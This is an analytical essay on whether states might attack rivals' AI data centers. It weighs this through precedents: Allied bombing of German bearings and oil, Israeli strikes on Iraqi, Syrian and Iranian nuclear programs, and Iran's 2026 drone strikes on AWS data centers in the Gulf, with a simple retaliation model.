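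Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese progress, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure. Society as a whole would prepare for AI-related disasters through stronger cyber defenses and better recovery plans.

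He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because peace then rested on each side's inability to strike first and on guaranteed retaliation. He is right about the contrast, but dispersing data centers would not by itself guarantee retaliation if the retaliatory forces do not depend on them. Dispersal would mainly make an attack less rewarding. Retaliation would still come from missiles, cyber units and other forces, which is consistent with his aim of preserving the ability to respond "across a wide range of tools".

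Mazarr's case for restraint rests mainly on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither government faces a single moment when it must strike or submit. He sees little sign that American or Chinese officials expect such a moment. If he is right, B stays modest and a government gives up little by keeping a promise not to attack. He concedes that a single, profound threshold could change this by forcing one or both sides to confront strategic defeat. He also admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

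## The bombing of German war industry, 1943 to 1945

Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war, many of them on the industry that supplied Germany's armed forces. Attacks on factories making weapons and parts did little to stop German forces from receiving more weapons, but attacks on fuel plants, which began in earnest in May 1944, grounded aircraft and stranded tanks within months.

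Much of the evidence comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945). The US secretary of war set up the Survey in November 1944, with positions for 300 civilians and 950 military personnel. Its staff inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, collected production records and questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders.

### The raids on Schweinfurt

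Ball bearings reduce friction between moving parts, and German war production depended on them. Plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, so Allied planners hoped that a few raids there would delay production of many weapons at once.

On August 17, 1943, 200 American B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt, and 36 of them were lost. In September the town's plants produced 35 percent as many bearings as before the raid. On October 14, 228 bombers returned and severely damaged the plants. They had flown beyond the range of their fighter escort, and German fighters and anti-aircraft guns destroyed 62 and damaged another 138. These counts come from the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey, and others differ, but by any count the Americans could not sustain many such raids, and they did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

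The German government used the pause to appoint a commissioner, who could requisition any workers and materials he needed and began to disperse the bearing industry. Many machine tools had survived in buildings that the bombs had wrecked. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on their substantial stocks. Direct imports from Sweden met about a tenth of Germany's wartime needs. By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level despite further attacks. The Survey found no evidence that the campaign had "any measurable effect on essential war production".

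That finding does not show that Germany could have managed without bearings. The raids together used about 12,000 tons of bombs, roughly half of one percent of the wartime total, and the long pause came when the plants most needed repair. A heavier campaign without the pause might have ended differently.

### More aircraft, fewer pilots

Aircraft production recovered even faster. In the last week of February 1944, American bombers dropped 3,636 tons on German aircraft plants, and over the following weeks they hit every plant the Allies knew of. Yet the Luftwaffe accepted more aircraft in March than in January. It reportedly accepted 39,807 in all of 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. The industry had begun with a lot of spare capacity, and a new staff under Albert Speer, the armaments minister, divided production among small sites that were hard to bomb.

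These aircraft did not save the Luftwaffe, because the raids had drawn its fighters into battles with the bombers' new long-range escorts. According to *Defeat*, a chapter of Williamson Murray's history of the Luftwaffe, Germany lost 2,262 single-engine fighter pilots in the first five months of 1944. Its front-line units had started the year with 2,395. Replacements arrived with 60 to 80 hours in operational aircraft, while Allied pilots averaged 225. On D-Day the Luftwaffe's command in France flew fewer than 100 sorties in daylight, while the Allies flew 14,000 missions.

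The attack on aircraft factories therefore weakened German forces in the field, though mainly by killing the pilots who defended the factories. It would have had much less effect if Germany could have left the factories undefended.

### The oil campaign

Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, thought oil was Germany's weak point. In March 1944 he predicted that attacks on it would halve gasoline supplies within six months, force the Luftwaffe to keep fighting, and deprive its flying schools of fuel. Germany's aviation gasoline came from 13 synthetic fuel plants, with a small amount from three newer ones.

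On May 12, 1944, 935 bombers set out for the synthetic fuel plants. The Allies lost 46 of them, about 5 percent, compared with 27 percent in the second attack on Schweinfurt. Speer warned Hitler that Germany would soon have no fuel production worth mentioning if the attacks continued, and that its only hope was that the Allied air staff was as scatterbrained as Germany's.

Repair crews had nearly restored production when the bombers came back on May 28 and 29. According to the Survey, the synthetic plants made 175,000 tons of aviation gasoline in April, 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Their output of all fuels fell from an average of 310,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Production recovered a little in November and December but stayed far below its old level.

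A table in Murray's chapter shows a milder decline, with aviation fuel at 30 percent of capacity in September, 65 percent in November and 5 percent in February 1945. The table may define capacity differently, since Murray also writes that the raids had eliminated 98 percent of aviation fuel capacity by the end of July. *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*, a short history from the U.S. Air Force's Air University, is closer to the Survey. It puts the overall fall in petroleum, oil and lubricants (POL) at more than 90 percent by September.

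The largest plant, at Leuna, shows how much bombing this took. The Survey found that the first raid stopped production, although Murray puts the loss at only 18 percent of capacity. Several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about ten days. After the second raid it took six days to restart, and by early July it had reached 75 percent of capacity. Raids on July 7 and July 20 each stopped it for only two or three days. More frequent raids from the end of July kept it shut until October, and it never again ran at more than about a quarter of capacity. The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times over a year and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, 50 percent more than they dropped on the entire bearing industry.

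The Germans worked as hard on repairs as they had at Schweinfurt. Another commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, put up to 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction. But the synthetic plants were huge and interconnected, so he could not easily break them up, and the bombers usually returned before repairs were complete.

The Allies also had unusually good information about the results. Within days of the first raid, they learned from decoded German messages that the Luftwaffe was moving anti-aircraft guns from aircraft factories to fuel plants. On June 6 they read in a German order that fuel for training was barely sufficient and that the Luftwaffe had begun to use the high command's reserves. An American intelligence officer later said that such messages had kept the bombers on the same targets by convincing commanders that the shortages were general.

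### What the forces lost

Fuel stocks kept German forces from running short immediately. Aviation fuel stocks were higher in May 1944 than ever before, according to *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*, a page on 429sqn.ca, a website about a Canadian bomber squadron. Murray puts one special reserve at 119,738 tons, about three weeks of the synthetic plants' April output. Because of these reserves, he thinks attacks on railways helped the Normandy landings more than attacks on oil did. One German division needed five days to travel 200 miles to the invasion area.

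From May onward, however, Germany consumed more oil than it produced, and within six months it had almost exhausted its stocks. Flying schools lost fuel before combat units did. This kept aircraft in the air that summer but left the Luftwaffe with even fewer capable pilots afterward. In August, factories cut the time for running in a new aircraft engine from two hours to half an hour. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes in December, it lacked enough fuel for the operation and counted on capturing Allied supplies. It lost many tank units when they ran out of fuel. Early in 1945, according to the Survey, 1,200 tanks that the Germans had massed against the Soviet army in Poland could not move for lack of gasoline, and Soviet troops overran them.

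The raids also reduced the supply of explosives, because the synthetic fuel plants produced much of Germany's nitrogen. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. At first the government protected munitions by diverting nitrogen from farmers, who had been due to receive 54 percent of the supply. Munitions and other users then had enough as long as output stayed above about 34,500 tons a month. Once it fell well below that, factories began to fill out shells with rock salt.

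### How much the bombing achieved

Participants in the Survey disagreed about what it showed. Its summary called Allied air power "decisive" in Western Europe. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed its work on overall effects, later wrote in Outlook India that the strategic bombing had been "gravely disappointing". He called the attacks on bearing and aircraft plants "sadly useless" and noted that fighter production rose after them. Spaatz supposedly refused to read the Survey's work, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008).

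Galbraith's claims about bearings and aircraft output are well supported. The Survey also found that British raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had not substantially affected war production. But he counted the attacks on transportation among the disappointments too, which is hard to reconcile with the Survey's account. Weekly freight-car loadings fell from about 900,000 in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945, and without trains German industry could not get the coal it ran on. The Survey considered this the blow that completely disorganized the economy. Murray argues that the oil and transport campaigns reinforced each other, because the loss of oil took away the army's mobility by road and air while the attacks on transport took away its mobility by rail.

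Defenders of the bombing can also point to the resources Germany put into air defense. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), a page on a military history website, reproduces answers that Germans gave to Allied questions on this. The Germans estimated that anti-aircraft guns made up about 30 percent of all guns produced in 1944, and that radar and signals equipment for air defense took up at least half of the electrical industry's arms capacity. Without the raids, some of this could have gone to the front. The Survey thought such diversion mattered less until the last months of the war, because the German economy had so much slack. Any estimate of the effect therefore depends on a guess about what Germany would have produced and used without the bombing.

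Conditions also differed between the failed attacks on Schweinfurt and the successful ones on oil. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 in the second half of 1944, by which time they controlled the air. The Survey noted that attacking a target with poor results in 1943 might have produced major results a year later. So the choice of target was only part of the reason the oil campaign worked.

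### Stocks, lags and repeated attacks

Even so, a shortage of bearings affects an army more slowly than a shortage of fuel. Tanks already at the front have their bearings, so they can still fight if the factory runs out, and the army receives fewer new tanks only some weeks or months later. Forces consume fuel daily, however, and a tank without it is useless immediately.

Stocks add to the lag in both cases. Suppose that a country holds a stock S of some item, uses u of it each month, and can still produce p each month after an attack. The stock lasts for

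S ÷ (u − p) months.

Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, so a fall to 35 percent of its earlier output would have cut national output by about a third if other plants were unaffected. The table applies the formula to the Survey's output figures, with an invented stock equal to one month's normal use. It ignores imports and assumes that normal use equaled production before the attack.

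| Case | Output after attack, as a share of normal use | How long a one-month stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings, September 1943 | 67% | 3 months |
| Bearings, if redesign cuts use by a tenth | 67% | 4.4 months |
| Aviation gasoline, July 1944 | 17% | 1.2 months |
| Aviation gasoline, September 1944 | 3% | 1 month |

If manufacturers had been able to cut their use of bearings by a third, the stock would never have run out. Pilots had no substitute for gasoline and could only fly less.

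If repairs restore production before the stock runs out, the forces at the front are not affected, so the attacker has to strike again before the repairs are finished. The attackers waited four months before bombing Schweinfurt again, longer than a one-month stock of bearings would have lasted if the Germans had not redesigned their equipment. At Leuna they sometimes returned in less than two weeks. The Survey concluded that no single attack put any indispensable industry permanently out of action.

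Allied planners often misjudged which losses German industry could absorb. In June 1944 the American bomber command still ranked bearings as its second priority after oil, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Allies never systematically attacked German power stations, partly because they thought the grid could make up for local losses. The Survey found that it could not, and that destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 percent of generating capacity. A government planning to weaken a rival by attacking its industry may find it just as hard to predict which losses the rival can absorb.

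### Retaliation during the bombing

Germany could still attack Britain throughout the oil campaign. In June 1944, a month after the first big raid on the synthetic plants, it began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-2, a ballistic missile, followed in September, when aviation gasoline output fell to 5,000 tons. The V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, so the gasoline shortage did not stop the launches. Attacks with both weapons continued until March 1945.

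Allied raids aimed directly at these weapons had mixed results. Raids on launching sites appreciably delayed the first use of the V-1. The Survey judged that raids on the experimental station at Peenemünde, where German engineers had developed both weapons, came too late to be effective. By then, the V-1 was already in production near Kassel, and V-2 production had moved to an underground plant.

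In the decision rule, the share of retaliation removed, d, therefore depends on when the victim retaliates. The oil raids removed almost none of Germany's striking power in their first week, but by the following winter they had removed much of its army's and air force's power. A victim can retaliate with missiles within hours, so an attacker that relies on industrial damage for protection has to survive everything the victim can do before that damage takes effect.

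### Training clusters as factories, inference as fuel

A training cluster resembles a factory for future weapons, and in some ways it is even further removed from combat, because the model it produces may need months of testing and integration before a military unit can use it. If a new model would have reached an air force in a year, destroying the cluster may leave that air force weaker a year from now than it would have been, but next week it can fight with the same aircraft and software as before. The attacker gains a delay, as in any preventive denial strike, but d stays at zero during the period when retaliation is most likely.

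Inference resembles fuel if forces use it every day. An air force that relies on a model in a distant data center to choose targets would feel the loss at once. Inference is more exposed than fuel in one respect, because forces cannot save unused chip time for later. The stock S is therefore zero, apart from analyses already completed.

A government may instead have civilian capacity that it can take over, as Germany took nitrogen from its farmers. If the armed forces need a share m of the country's inference capacity, and the government can redirect all the rest, they go short only when an attack destroys more than 1 − m. Users of nitrogen other than farmers needed about 46 percent of the supply, so they could withstand a loss of 54 percent, but the actual loss was about 73 percent. If the armed forces needed 5 percent of inference capacity (an invented figure), an attacker would have to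 destroy more than 95 percent of it to leave them short. The margin would be much smaller if secret military work could run only at a few approved sites, since the attacker could ignore all the others.

Unlike fuel, an AI model is not used up when it runs. Germany's fuel reserves shrank every day that Leuna was shut, but engineers can copy a model to other sites before an attack. Since a copy may need only a few servers, a country that had lost most of its data centers might still run the models its forces depend on most. Replacing the destroyed chips, however, could take far longer than recovering a lathe from the rubble at Schweinfurt.

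Modern missiles might also need fewer attempts than the bombers did, since only about a fifth of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. But a victim that can repair sites or shift its work elsewhere would still force the attacker to return. The Allies could go back to Leuna 22 times because they controlled the sky and were already fighting a total war against Germany. Before ordering a second raid, a government that struck a rival's data centers in peacetime would have to consider how the rival might retaliate for the first.

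## Preventive strikes on nuclear programs

The closest precedents for a peacetime attack on a rival's training clusters are preventive strikes on nuclear programs. These are rare. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) counted arguably three by then: the sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and its bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Governments had considered others, including an American attack on China's program during the Cold War. The states they attacked were suspected of working toward a nuclear option but were not yet on the threshold of having weapons.

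### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The attack took less than two minutes and destroyed the reactor before it had begun to operate. Dan Reiter (2005) writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that Israel had first tried methods short of an airstrike. In 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging two reactor cores intended for Iraq, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program.

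Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor left Iraq's armed forces intact, but Iraq did not use them against Israel. It took its case to the United Nations Security Council, which unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq was already fighting a major war with Iran, and its Scud missiles could not reach Israel from Iraqi territory. Israel therefore had little reason to fear retaliation and no need to weaken Iraq's forces to prevent it.

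How much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still in dispute. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter thinks the raid caused no substantial delay, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of how much it could produce a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5. Diverting enough for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times, in a building where French technicians worked every day. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped.

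The raid also seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. He had imprisoned Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, in 1979. After the attack, he brought Jafar back and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities, and Iraq used the ruined reactor as evidence that its nuclear projects were over.

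Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a history based on new Iraqi sources, found that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. The attack triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Though grossly inefficient, the program had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later. American documents described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained Iraq's ambitions before the attack.

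Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer differ on what came before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, which would mean the raid expanded an existing effort. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several others with knowledge of the program have accused of exaggeration or worse.

The best defense of the raid is that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. In Reiter's summary, Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it failed to master in time. Reiter answers that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that Iraq had not solved other problems, such as the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The raid's reputation owes a good deal to the war that followed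 Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, because that war ended the program. Without it, Israel might have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq by the middle of the decade.

### Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor in the Deir ez-Zor region of eastern Syria. Syria, unlike Iraq in 1981, had missiles that could reach Israeli cities. Israel did not strike the missiles, and Syria did not fire them. The Syrian government denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the site and is not known to have built another. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

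Israel could not have been sure of that outcome. *The Begin Doctrine*, an analysis from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), lists a wide-scale response, from missile fire to all-out war, among the risks of such attacks, particularly where the two countries share a border.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests why the Syrian program ended while Iraq's grew and Iran's might speed up. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a foreign supplier. A state that can already make its own fissile material can rebuild faster, has more invested in the program, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. States in between might rebuild or give up. The same distinction applies to AI, since a country that buys all its chips abroad would have much more trouble replacing a destroyed training cluster than a country that makes its own chips.

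### Iran, June 2025

Iran was a more dangerous target than Iraq or Syria. It had about 2,500 ballistic missiles, by Israeli estimates, and had fired on Israel twice in 2024. When Israel attacked on the night of June 12, 2025, it targeted those missiles as well as the nuclear program. *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), describes the operation as a response to both. According to Daily Excelsior's *Israel struck 1,480 targets in Iran during 12-day war, dropped 3,500 munitions*, Israel bombed eight nuclear sites, among other targets.

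Israel's first strikes killed the commander of Iran's missile force. Within days, the Israeli air force claimed full control of the air and the destruction of 120 mobile launchers (FPRI 2025). Iran fired far fewer missiles than it had planned because Israel had hit the launchers and silos Iran meant to use, according to the Institute for the Study of War's (ISW) *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition*. Iran's barrages shrank from about 40 missiles to a handful. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* reported that the Israeli military thought Iran was having trouble coordinating large attacks and was not simply saving its missiles.

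Iran nevertheless launched about 550 missiles in 12 days. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that about 50 landed in Israel and five of those killed 20 civilians.

The United States joined in on June 22 and struck only nuclear sites. It dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on the buried enrichment plant at Fordow. The next day, after giving advance warning, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The attack killed nobody, President Trump thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire followed on June 24.

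It is hard to say how much the Israeli strikes reduced Iran's ability to retaliate. The Israeli military claimed to have destroyed around 250 launchers, or two-thirds of the total, and 1,000 missiles, according to The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*. The launchers mattered more because Iran had more missiles than it could fire at once. *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (2025), from JINSA, an American think tank that favors close military ties with Israel, projected that Iran's launches would have fallen to fewer than five a day by June 30, from an average of about 46 during the war. But JINSA also expected Iran to keep hitting population centers once or twice a day because it had switched to better missiles and tactics.

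The value of d would have been about 0.9 if measured by launches, but at most 0.5 to 0.75 if measured by missiles getting through, since about four a day had landed in Israel during the war. JINSA argues that the loss of launchers was nonetheless a likely reason Iran wanted to stop fighting.

### The war of 2026

The reduction did not last. Israel estimated that Iran had about 100 launchers left in June 2025 and about 470 before the next war began on February 28, 2026. The two counts may use different definitions of a launcher, but Simone Ledeen, a former Pentagon official, also said that Iran had fully rebuilt its arsenal in those eight months, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes* (2026).

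This time the United States and Israel attacked together, and keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons was only one part of a much larger war. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel's defense minister called the attack pre-emptive, though Iran denied that it had been about to attack. Trump said the aim was regime change. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that the attackers concentrated on conventional military targets and that the United States largely avoided nuclear ones.

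Killing the leadership did not prevent retaliation. Iran had prepared for such an attack by giving local units authority to act, and they launched missiles and drones within hours. These hit Israel, American radars and bases around the Gulf, oil facilities and, as the next section describes, data centers. Iran also blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. Much of this cross-domain retaliation did not depend on the ballistic missiles the attackers were trying hardest to destroy.

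Launches at Israel fell from about 80 on the first day to 30 on the third, then held at 10 to 20 a day for weeks, according to This is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact*. The article also cites an Israeli estimate that strikes had hit about 60 percent of the launchers. By November Iran had fired at least 2,200 ballistic missiles and more than 4,900 attack drones in all, according to Bloomberg Economics figures in The Jewish Chronicle's *Iran 'building 50 missiles a month' in push to replenish arsenal*. The attacks used up at least 1,000 American Patriot interceptors, about 18 months of production.

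In April the White House claimed to have "razed" Iran's missile arsenal and its capacity to make more. In November American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles. Yeni Şafak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports* says officials had low confidence in that estimate because they could not tell how many missiles were ready to fire and how many were in storage. The remaining missiles seem to have some deterrent effect. Gulf states warned against renewed fighting because they feared Iranian strikes, and Washington was relying on sanctions and a blockade instead of another major offensive.

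### How far the strikes set Iran back

Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterward they estimated nine to 12 months, and that had not changed by May 2026, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The estimate starts from when Iran decides to build a weapon, so it does not shrink as time passes. By this measure, two wars added about six months of warning.

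Others estimated a much larger setback. An Israeli military spokesman said in June 2025 that the program had been set back by years. A European diplomat told the news agency AFP that officials first described a setback of several years, then revised it to several months, according to Swissinfo's *El programa nuclear iraní fue golpeado pero no eliminado* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judged that the 2026 strikes caused a very large setback. In May 2026, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported the institute's findings, which included the complete destruction of a site meant for making part of a bomb's trigger and severe damage to a heavy water plant.

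Part of the disagreement over how long the strikes delayed Iran is probably about what to count. Iran lost a great deal of equipment, and many of its scientists are dead. The American strike on Fordow likely destroyed all the centrifuges there, which had produced nearly 90 percent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, as Moore, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) reported in *Iran Update, June 27, 2025*. But the uranium may have survived. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent a weapon requires, and at least half of it may lie in tunnels at Isfahan. The 440 kilograms could be enough for up to 10 bombs after further processing, according to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). An analyst who counts destroyed buildings will therefore estimate a longer delay than one who asks how soon Iran could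 make one bomb from what it still has.

A strike on a training cluster could destroy the chips but not the saved weights, just as a strike on a nuclear program can destroy the centrifuges but not the uranium. An Israeli diplomatic source told AFP that strikes on Iranian universities had hit data centers holding the country's nuclear knowledge, but Iran may have kept copies elsewhere.

The attacks also left outsiders unable to monitor Iran's program, as the raid on Osirak had done in Iraq. Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable", according to JNS's *IAEA: Unable to verify Iran halted enrichment after June war* (2026). By June the agency had no information on the enriched uranium stockpile, as the Associated Press reported in *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear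 facilities hit in war* (2026). A rival government without that information has to guess how much material remains, and it will want to strike again if its estimate is high.

### Why a denial strike may widen

In Iraq and Syria, Israel bombed only a reactor. In Iran, it attacked launchers, air defenses and commanders as well as nuclear sites. The decision rule may explain the difference. Destroying some of the victim's missiles raises d, which may be worthwhile if retaliation is likely and painful, but gains the attacker almost nothing if the victim is unlikely to retaliate or can do little harm.

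However, an attack on the victim's forces also makes retaliation more likely, because the victim may fire its missiles before it loses them. Let q₀ be the chance of retaliation if the attacker hits only the prize, q₁ the chance if it hits the forces too, and k the cost of the extra strikes. Widening the attack is cheaper for the attacker if

q₁ × C × (1 − d) + k < q₀ × C.

The table uses invented numbers, with q₁ equal to 1 and k equal to 10.

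| Victim | Damage from full retaliation (C) | Chance of retaliation after a narrow strike (q₀) | Share of retaliation a wider strike removes (d) | Expected loss, narrow strike | Expected loss, wider strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or busy elsewhere | 20 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 18 |
| Strong, with missiles the attacker can find | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 80 | 50 |
| Nuclear-armed, with well-hidden forces | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 300 | 810 |

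The attacker loses less by widening the attack only in the middle row. Iraq in 1981 resembles the first row, and Iran resembles the middle one. The attacker is therefore under the most pressure to widen the attack when the victim is strong enough to hurt it and exposed enough to be worth disarming.

A longer campaign adds to that pressure. Israel needed less than two minutes at Osirak, so it had no further sorties to protect. Iran's nuclear sites were numerous, defended and partly underground. Attacking them took days, during which Israeli cities were under fire and Israeli aircraft had to keep flying through Iranian airspace. Bombing data centers repeatedly, as the Allies bombed Leuna, would give the attacker the same reasons to strike launchers and air defenses.

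### Why it need not

Two wars between the same opponents are weak evidence for a general tendency. Israel also regarded Iran's missiles as a grave threat whether or not Iran ever built a bomb, and destroying them was one of the main aims of the 2026 campaign. So Israel might have attacked them even if it had thought Iran would not retaliate for the loss of its nuclear sites.

Syria is a counterexample, because Israel bombed only the reactor even though Syria could have hit back hard. Israel bet that the Syrian government would prefer to stay quiet if it could save face. An attack on Syria's missile force would have made silence impossible. Retaliation therefore depends on the victim's willingness as well as its means, and the attacker can influence that willingness by limiting the strike.

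The American raid of June 2025 offers some support for this. The United States hit nuclear sites and said it was not seeking regime change, and Iran responded with a limited attack on one base. In 2026 the United States helped kill Iran's leader and called for the government's overthrow, and Iran attacked targets across the region. The comparison is imperfect, because Israel had spent ten days wearing down Iran's missile force before the 2025 raid, and Iran may have been looking for a way out. But Iran still had many shorter-range missiles that could reach American bases in the Gulf, and it chose to use very few.

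The case for a narrow strike is even stronger against a nuclear-armed rival. In the table's last row, the attacker would do better to widen the attack only if it thought the chance of retaliation after a narrow strike was above 81 percent, and a government that believed this would probably not strike at all. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck, who predicted that after an Osirak-style raid on North Korea, "they will be coming south." The strongest potential victims may be missing from the historical record because their forces deterred any attack.

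A nuclear-armed victim might still not recognize that a strike was narrow. After 2025 and 2026, a government that saw missiles hit its data centers would have reason to wonder whether its launchers were next, and it might disperse them or raise their alert level before it found out. If the attacker mistook those precautions for preparations to fire, its estimate of q₀ would rise, perhaps enough to make it attack the launchers after all.

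## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. It was probably the first time a country had deliberately bombed commercial data centers.

Iran was retaliating, so this was not a first strike. But the attack raises the same question about d, because the American military is a large AWS customer and runs some of its targeting software on AWS computers. If the drones had shut that software down, Iran would have weakened the air campaign against it without hitting any aircraft.

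### The attacks and the damage

AWS groups its data centers into 39 regions worldwide, each with at least three "availability zones" (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are no more than 100 kilometers apart, and fast links let one take over from another. This protects customers against a fire or power failure in a single zone.

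The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. They damaged the buildings and the power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In Bahrain, a drone that exploded near an AWS facility took down one zone. Payment companies, several large Emirati banks, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, reported disruptions.

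Accounts disagree about the time of the attack. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts the UAE strikes before sunrise. But the AWS notice that 404 Media quoted puts the first impact at 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the UAE.

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) then claimed another attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. By April 30, neither the UAE nor the Bahrain region could support customers' applications, and AWS had suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

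On September 15, AWS announced that some customer data was permanently lost, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). In the UAE, AWS could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, it could not recover anything that customers had kept only in that region. Most customers had already moved.

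Data centers in Iran were also attacked. On March 11, an apparently American or Israeli missile struck a Tehran data center run by the state-owned Bank Sepah, according to an analysis that Georgia Tech republished. Asia Society says the bank was targeted for its alleged ties to the Iranian military. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centers in the city, one of them reportedly linked to the IRGC.

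The strike on Bank Sepah came ten days after the attack on AWS, so it cannot have provoked that attack. It might have been retaliation in kind, but the bank's alleged military ties would have been reason enough to strike it. Either way, the strike did not stop Iran from attacking. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an AWS data center in Bahrain on April 1, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

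### Why Iran attacked them

According to the Fars News Agency, Iran attacked the Bahrain facility to find out how such data centers were helping its enemies' armed forces and spies. This explanation is odd because attacking a data center is a poor way to learn what it does. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, explains that the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to establish that a target is military before attacking it.

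It is unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site on March 1. Amazon described a strike "in close proximity" to the facility. The drone may have narrowly missed the data center or been aimed at something else nearby, in which case Fars claimed credit for an accident. But RUSI's analysts judge it highly likely that the two direct hits in the UAE were deliberate, because Iran had been hitting targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and a data center is large.

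The same analysts think Iran almost certainly did not know whether American or Israeli forces were using these data centers, so it could not have been confident that the strikes would weaken those forces. They suggest that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf states, hurt American technology companies and disrupt daily life. The Georgia Tech article suggests that Iran may simply have hit the data centers because it could. They are large, fragile and have no air defenses of their own. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and some that got through hit airports and hotels.

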